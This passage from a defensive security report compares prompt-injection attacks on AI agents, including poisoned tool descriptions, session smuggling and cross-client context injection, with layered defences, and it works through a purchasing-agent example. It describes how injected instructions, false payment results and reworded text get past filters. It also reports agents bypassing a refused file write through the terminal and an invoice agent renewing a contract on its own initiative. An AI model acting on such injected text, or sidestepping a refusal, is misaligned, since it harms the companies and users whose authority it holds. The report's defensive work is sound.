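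The section on "log injection" in Sharif's draft covers forged entries. The NSA's broader rule, to treat every output as untrusted input to the next stage, fits this case better. An agent that reads logs should have no tools that change anything, and ordinary code should give it the structured fields first, such as times, identifiers and tool names. When it needs the messages themselves, its software should label them as outside text, even though they now come from the company's own database.

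## Layering the defences: the cases compared and one deployment worked through

Five attacks show how much each kind of defence can do: the poisoned hotel card in Keysight's test, the session smuggling in which Unit 42's research assistant extracted a portfolio and triggered a share purchase, the switched tool description that exposed WhatsApp messages, the comment that could start Google's fixing agent, and the rival customer who gets into another company's conversation with a supplier.

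In the table, "stops" means that a defence working as designed prevents the harm and still lets the agent do its job. "Limits" means that it prevents part of the harm or makes it less likely, and "detects" means that it leaves evidence afterwards. Authority limits include withheld tools, logins with narrow permissions, and ownership checks. Policy checks are fixed rules about tool calls and tool definitions.

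| Attack | Signing | Authority limits | Policy checks | User approval | Filters | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned card | No effect | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Detects |
| Smuggled session | No effect | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Detects |
| Poisoned tool | No effect | Limits | Stops | Limits | Limits | Detects |
| Agent-to-agent trigger | No effect | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Detects |
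| Cross-client context injection | No effect | Stops | Limits | No effect | Limits | Detects |

Signing does poorly in the table because it works against an impostor or somebody who alters a card on its way to the client, and none of these five attacks needs either. The hotel agent could have signed its own poisoned card, the comment on Google's repository did come from adk-bot, and the rival customer has a valid login.

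Policy checks limit but do not prevent the smuggled session and the context injection, because the stolen information leaves in ordinary replies. A rule about tool calls can block the share purchase but not the leak of the portfolio. Withholding the portfolio from the model that talks to outsiders prevents that leak, and checking who owns each conversation prevents the context injection.

In the WhatsApp case, a stored fingerprint catches the changed description, but a tool that was hostile from the start would pass that check. Authority limits help less here because a WhatsApp server has to read messages to be useful.

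User approval isn't rated "stops" in any of the cases. A maintainer could approve a fix for a poisoned issue in good faith, and a user might approve a share purchase without reading the screen. In the context injection case, nobody at the victim company sees the rival's message. The company's own log would also look normal, and only the supplier's log would show two customers in one conversation.

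### What the attacks have in common

In each case, text that an outsider could influence reached an agent through a channel that the victim's software trusted. The agent held the victim's authority through a web tool, a trading login, access to messages, a collaborator account or a store of past conversations. Lisichkin observes that each part of Google's set-up was defensible on its own, but that the weakness was in how the parts connected.

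The protocols' own software does little to break this pattern. MCP requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reports that five injected texts passed through MCP's software kit unchanged. The paper's combined model of MCP and A2A shows how such text can pass through a shared bridge and affect what an agent delegates over A2A.

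The attacks differ in how much time the defender has. An attacker who poisons a card or a tool description writes the text before any work begins, so a reviewer has time to examine it. In a smuggled session, the attacker adapts within seconds. An outsider can open one GitHub issue after another until one works. The rival customer may not need to inject an instruction, because a polite question about the agreed discount could be enough, and a filter would not flag it.

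The cases also differ in who can fix the problem. In four of them, the companies and users whose agents were misled could have protected themselves, but a customer whose conversation leaks to a rival depends entirely on the supplier.

### Start by removing capabilities

An agent cannot misuse a tool it doesn't have, however persuasive the text it reads. Removing a tool also causes no false alarms and needs no upkeep, so it should come before any other defence. Two tests help decide what to remove.

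The first is the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) notes that vendors usually fixed such data thefts by blocking the external channel, which could be as small as loading an image from an address that contained the stolen text. But no vendor can do that for users who combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages. GitHub's MCP server had all three capabilities on its own, since it could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests.

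Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test from theft to other harm. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation. The bank-account theft shows why property C includes changes of state, since the thief can take the company's money without sending any data out.

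Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. To remove A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. To remove B, it works in a test environment with no real data. To remove C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds private details would need a person to confirm every booking and payment. It could also be restricted to opening web addresses returned by a trusted source, because an address the assistant composes itself can carry private data out.

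The properties can also change during a session, as long as the attack path stays blocked. An agent might read the open web first and then permanently lose its outside connection before it accesses internal systems.

Counting properties can still mislead. Google's triage agent looks like A and C without B, yet its comments could trigger another agent with much more access. An implementer therefore has to count what an agent's output can trigger as well as the agent's own tools. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers or a user who confirms a warning blindly.

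The purchasing agent has all three properties because it reads quotes (A), can see supplier records (B) and places orders (C). The company could drop A by buying from a fixed price list, or drop C by having the agent draft orders for an employee to send. If the company wants the agent to fetch quotes and act on them, it needs the remaining layers.

### Authority, rules and approval

The next step is to narrow what the remaining tools are authorised to do. AGNTCY points out that registering an agent with a login server can cap the permissions the agent may request, but that nothing in the ordinary process ties those permissions to a task's objective or duration. The company can partly make up for this by issuing a short-lived token for each order and storing the order's limits where the ordering software can check them.

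Limits on amount and recipient may not be enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that it notices is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The purchasing agent's order tool should therefore accept only one-off purchases of listed parts.

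The guide also offers a useful measure called the maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another person or system makes an independent decision. If orders above €10,000 need approval, a single unapproved order can cost at most €10,000. But without a limit on the daily total, an attacker could try ten orders of €9,000.

Policy checks come third because someone must write and maintain a rule for each tool, and the earlier steps leave fewer tools. OpenAI advises placing each check as close as possible to the effect it limits. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) shows why with Varda, a fictional travel agent that may book a flight only after a payment. An attacker inserts a false payment result into the conversation, and the model goes on to book the flight. The booking tool can prevent this by looking up the transaction in the payment database instead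 of relying on the agent's report.

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a refund agent, with sample code, that allows a similar comparison. The agent signs every change to the database, runs generated code in a sandbox without network access, and sends its work through a gateway with fixed rules. An attacker demands $10,000 for an order worth $149. The gateway's list of forbidden phrases would miss the attack because its wording differs slightly from every phrase on the list. The signature wouldn't help either, since a misled agent would sign the refund correctly. The rule about amounts would block it, but that rule only checks for "149.00" somewhere in the database command, so a real system should compare the refund field with the order.

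A rule also has to cover every route to the same effect. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) tested three agent programs and found that models often tried another way after a refusal. When one program's file tool refused to write outside a safe folder, the model wrote the file through the terminal.

Human approval comes fourth because people's attention is limited. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. More worryingly, in a test that Hyrax recounts, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

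Anthropic used these results to justify asking users less often, but approving a command in a coding session is unlike approving a payment. In the same account, users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, which is a reason to keep approval for larger decisions. Reviewing one order with its price and purpose is more like reviewing a plan. Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic's caution that its automatic check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

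### Filters and records

Filters come fifth because they depend on how a model reads text, and Willison considers a 95% catch rate a failing grade in web security. They are still useful where no rule applies, and labelling outside text takes almost no effort.

Han tested labels that identify a channel as untrusted. One agent program already put such a label on A2A messages, and its model refused an attack in every run. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, the attack succeeded in 60% of 20 runs. Labels on tools and on the agent's memory had a similar effect:

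| Channel | Attack success without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| A2A messages | 60% | 0% |
| Tools | 95% | 0% |
| Memory | 35% | 0% |

These zeros are easy to overrate because Han tested one attack on one model, chosen because the results had differed so much between programs, and did not rewrite the attack to get around the labels. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues got past similar marking. The tests do show that labelling A2A messages is not enough if hostile text can also enter through tools or memory.

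Recording comes last in this order because it prevents nothing, but the company should switch on basic logs on the first day. It needs them to learn which tools the agent uses before deciding what to remove. OpenAI's minimum record includes the person who started the work, the agent, the task, each action and its destination, the approvals and the result. The records should also help staff respond quickly. Staff need to be able to both stop a task and revoke tokens, because stopping a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a token does not stop work already under way.

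### An honest quote

Suppose the company builds the whole stack. The agent can read supplier records, message approved suppliers and place orders. It cannot change records, send email or open web pages. It uses CaMeL's two-model design, so the planning model never reads the quote. Orders above €10,000 need the employee's approval.

1. The employee asks the agent to get a quote for 40 pumps from supplier 112 and to order them if the total is no more than €40,000. The software stores these words, creates a trace identifier and obtains a token that expires within the hour.
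2. The software fetches the supplier's Agent Card. The signature matches the key on file, and the fingerprint matches the copy that staff approved. No model reads the card.
3. The agent asks the supplier's agent for a quote. A rule confirms that the supplier is approved and that the message contains the part and the quantity but not the €40,000 ceiling.
4. The supplier's agent sets the task to "input required" and asks where to deliver. The quarantined model, which has no tools, matches the question to a short list of facts the company is willing to share. Ordinary code sends the delivery address.
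5. The quote arrives, with a price of €36,000 and delivery in three weeks. The filter finds nothing suspicious. The quarantined model returns the price and the date, and the software labels both as coming from the supplier's agent.
6. The agent calls the order tool with the supplier's number, the items and the total. The policy confirms that the supplier and the items came from the employee's request, and that the total is within the ceiling and the employee's own €50,000 limit. The tool has no field for a bank account.
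7. The employee sees an approval screen with the order, the €36,000 total, the account on file and the €35,600 that the company paid last time. The employee approves.
8. The ordering software checks the approval itself, sends the order and schedules the payment to the account on file. The log links every step to the original request.

The employee has answered one prompt, and the screen contained nothing that a model wrote.

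### A hostile quote

Now suppose an attacker controls the supplier's agent. The request and the card are unchanged, and both checks in step 2 succeed because the card is genuine.

In step 4, the supplier's agent asks for the company's budget and its recent orders. Neither is on the list of facts to share, so the code blocks the request and alerts a member of staff. A more patient attacker would ask only for the delivery address and wait.

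In step 5, the quote contains a price of €39,900 and an instruction to change the supplier's bank account. The filter may catch the instruction. If it doesn't, the instruction reaches the quarantined model, which has no tools and can return only a price and a date, so the new account number isn't passed on.

The order in step 6 passes every check because €39,900 is below the ceiling. In step 7, the approval screen shows that the price has risen by 12% since the last order. The employee can call the supplier on the number already on file, refuse the order, or accept the price. If the employee accepts, the company pays the real supplier €39,900 for pumps worth €36,000. It overpays by €3,900, but no money reaches the attacker's account.

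### One failure at a time

The next table keeps the hostile supplier and lets each layer fail in turn while the others work.

| Failed layer | How it fails | Worst outcome left |
|---|---|---|
| Removed capabilities | Somebody gives the agent `update_supplier` again | The policy refuses the call, and the company loses some staff time |
| Authority limits | The token covers every supplier and never expires | An intruder who also steals the agent's key can place unwanted orders of up to €10,000 each |
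| Policy checks | The software allows every call | A careless plan reveals the ceiling, and the supplier quotes just under €40,000 |
| User approval | The employee approves without reading | The company overpays by €3,900 |
| Filters | They miss the instruction | The employee still sees the 12% rise and decides |
| Signing | A thief steals the supplier's key and signs a false card | If staff also accept the changed card, an impostor learns what the company is buying and sets the price |
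| Audit | The log is incomplete | The company cannot find the source of the false price or other orders it affected |

In most rows, the company loses a few thousand euros at worst, because the payment still goes to the account on file. The stolen token is the exception, since the intruder could repeat the order until somebody noticed. A daily limit in the ordering software would cap that loss.

Two failures together can lose the company an entire payment. Suppose the company restores `update_supplier` so that employees can correct phone numbers, and relaxes the policy to allow it. A false account number from a quote can then enter the supplier's record, and the payment for the next order goes to the thief.

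The approval screen would not reveal this theft, because it shows the account from the same record. Layers that rely on the same fact fail together, just as two filters trained on similar examples miss the same attacks. Finance staff should therefore handle changes of bank account, since they can confirm each one by phone.

### What the stack costs

Unfinished tasks are usually a bigger drawback of these defences than delay. CaMeL lowered GPT-4o's completion rate by almost 30 percentage points, though the drop may be smaller with newer models. AttestMCP and the defences in the six-agent study added only a fraction of a second.

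According to Resilient Cyber, Claude Code's automatic check wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and misses 17% of the actions in which the agent goes further than it should. The misses are a reason to put the check behind fixed rules, as OpenAI advises for any check that relies on a model's judgement.

The company's own numbers matter more than any of these. Suppose it handles 2,000 quotes a year and filters two texts for each, a question and the quote itself. If the filter wrongly flags 2.3% of texts, the rate in the six-agent study, and errors are independent, it will delay about 91 purchases a year (2,000 × (1 − 0.977²)). At ten minutes each, that is 15 hours of staff time. If every order also needs two minutes of approval, approvals take 67 hours. The €10,000 approval threshold reduces that to 17 hours if only a quarter of orders exceed it, and employees are more likely to read the prompts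 that remain.

Anthropic reports that teams using the automatic check submit about 25% more pull requests than others. Part of the difference may come from not having to wait for approvals, but the teams chose the feature and may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

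### What one company can do alone

The purchasing company itself put in place almost everything that protected the payment. It could remove tools, look up the account in its own records and show an approval screen without the supplier doing anything. Other defences depend on the supplier, and a few depend on agents that neither company has chosen.

| One company alone | Both companies | A shared standard |
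|---|---|---|
| Remove tools and narrow logins | Exchange signing keys | A record of the original requester that every agent passes on |
| Check tool calls and approvals in ordinary code | Agree on a quote format with no field for bank details | An owner for each conversation |
| Label and filter incoming text | Return signed receipts | A common way to prove that an agent has a skill |
| Keep copies of all messages | Accept each other's login tokens | A field for the operation that a message requests |

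Provenance is the clearest example of a defence that needs a standard. The purchasing company can record that the quote came from supplier 112, but it can't record that one sentence came from a freight company unless the supplier's agent passes that on. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the protocol should define the record of the original requester because every participant has to enforce it. A2A's own identifiers do not provide this record, because each broker (a program that passes requests between agents) creates new ones, as MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* explains.

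Two companies can agree on some of this by contract before a standard exists. They could also adopt the direct channel between a user and a service that *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) proposes. Such agreements are practical for a company with ten suppliers, but hardly for one with thousands.

Conversation ownership is in the standard's column because customers cannot rely on it until every supplier must provide it. But a supplier can add the check today, and shared software can spread it faster than a new specification. MCP's Python SDK had a comparable flaw in its experimental support for tasks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026), any client could read or cancel another client's tasks, a flaw rated 7.6 out of 10 for severity. Developers could fix it by updating to version 1.27.2, without waiting for a change to the protocol.

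A new clause in a standard will protect few users until the common software development kits apply it by default, as with MCP's rule about sanitising tool output.

### When fewer layers are enough

A small business shouldn't build this whole stack for a simple agent. SC Media's article notes that pilot projects fail when their agents are too constrained to be useful, and OpenAI warns that awkward controls push people towards unsupervised tools. An elaborate policy that one busy person never updates may also be worse than a short one.

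The Rule of Two is a reasonable way to choose defences. A research assistant that reads public web pages and holds no private data or logins needs a sandbox and little else. Its owner has to accept that a page may mislead the assistant, and should check any important findings before relying on them.

Suppose a shop with five suppliers wants an agent to compare quotes. The agent can read the quotes and fill in a draft order, but the owner sends the order and pays from the shop's usual account, so the agent cannot spend money. At three drafts a day, the owner can read each one carefully. The shop can do without card signing because the owner can enter the five suppliers' addresses by hand. It can also do without a second model, a filter or a trace across companies. It should keep the quotes and drafts in case something goes wrong.

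Having one administrator for all the agents, which Unit 42 considers safer, is also a reason to choose a simpler design. But Google ran both agents in its repository, and a stranger could still reach one through the other. Lisichkin says protections such as required human review kept the attacks from compromising the repository. The shop's equivalent is the owner's control of the payment, which is the layer to keep if the shop can maintain only one.
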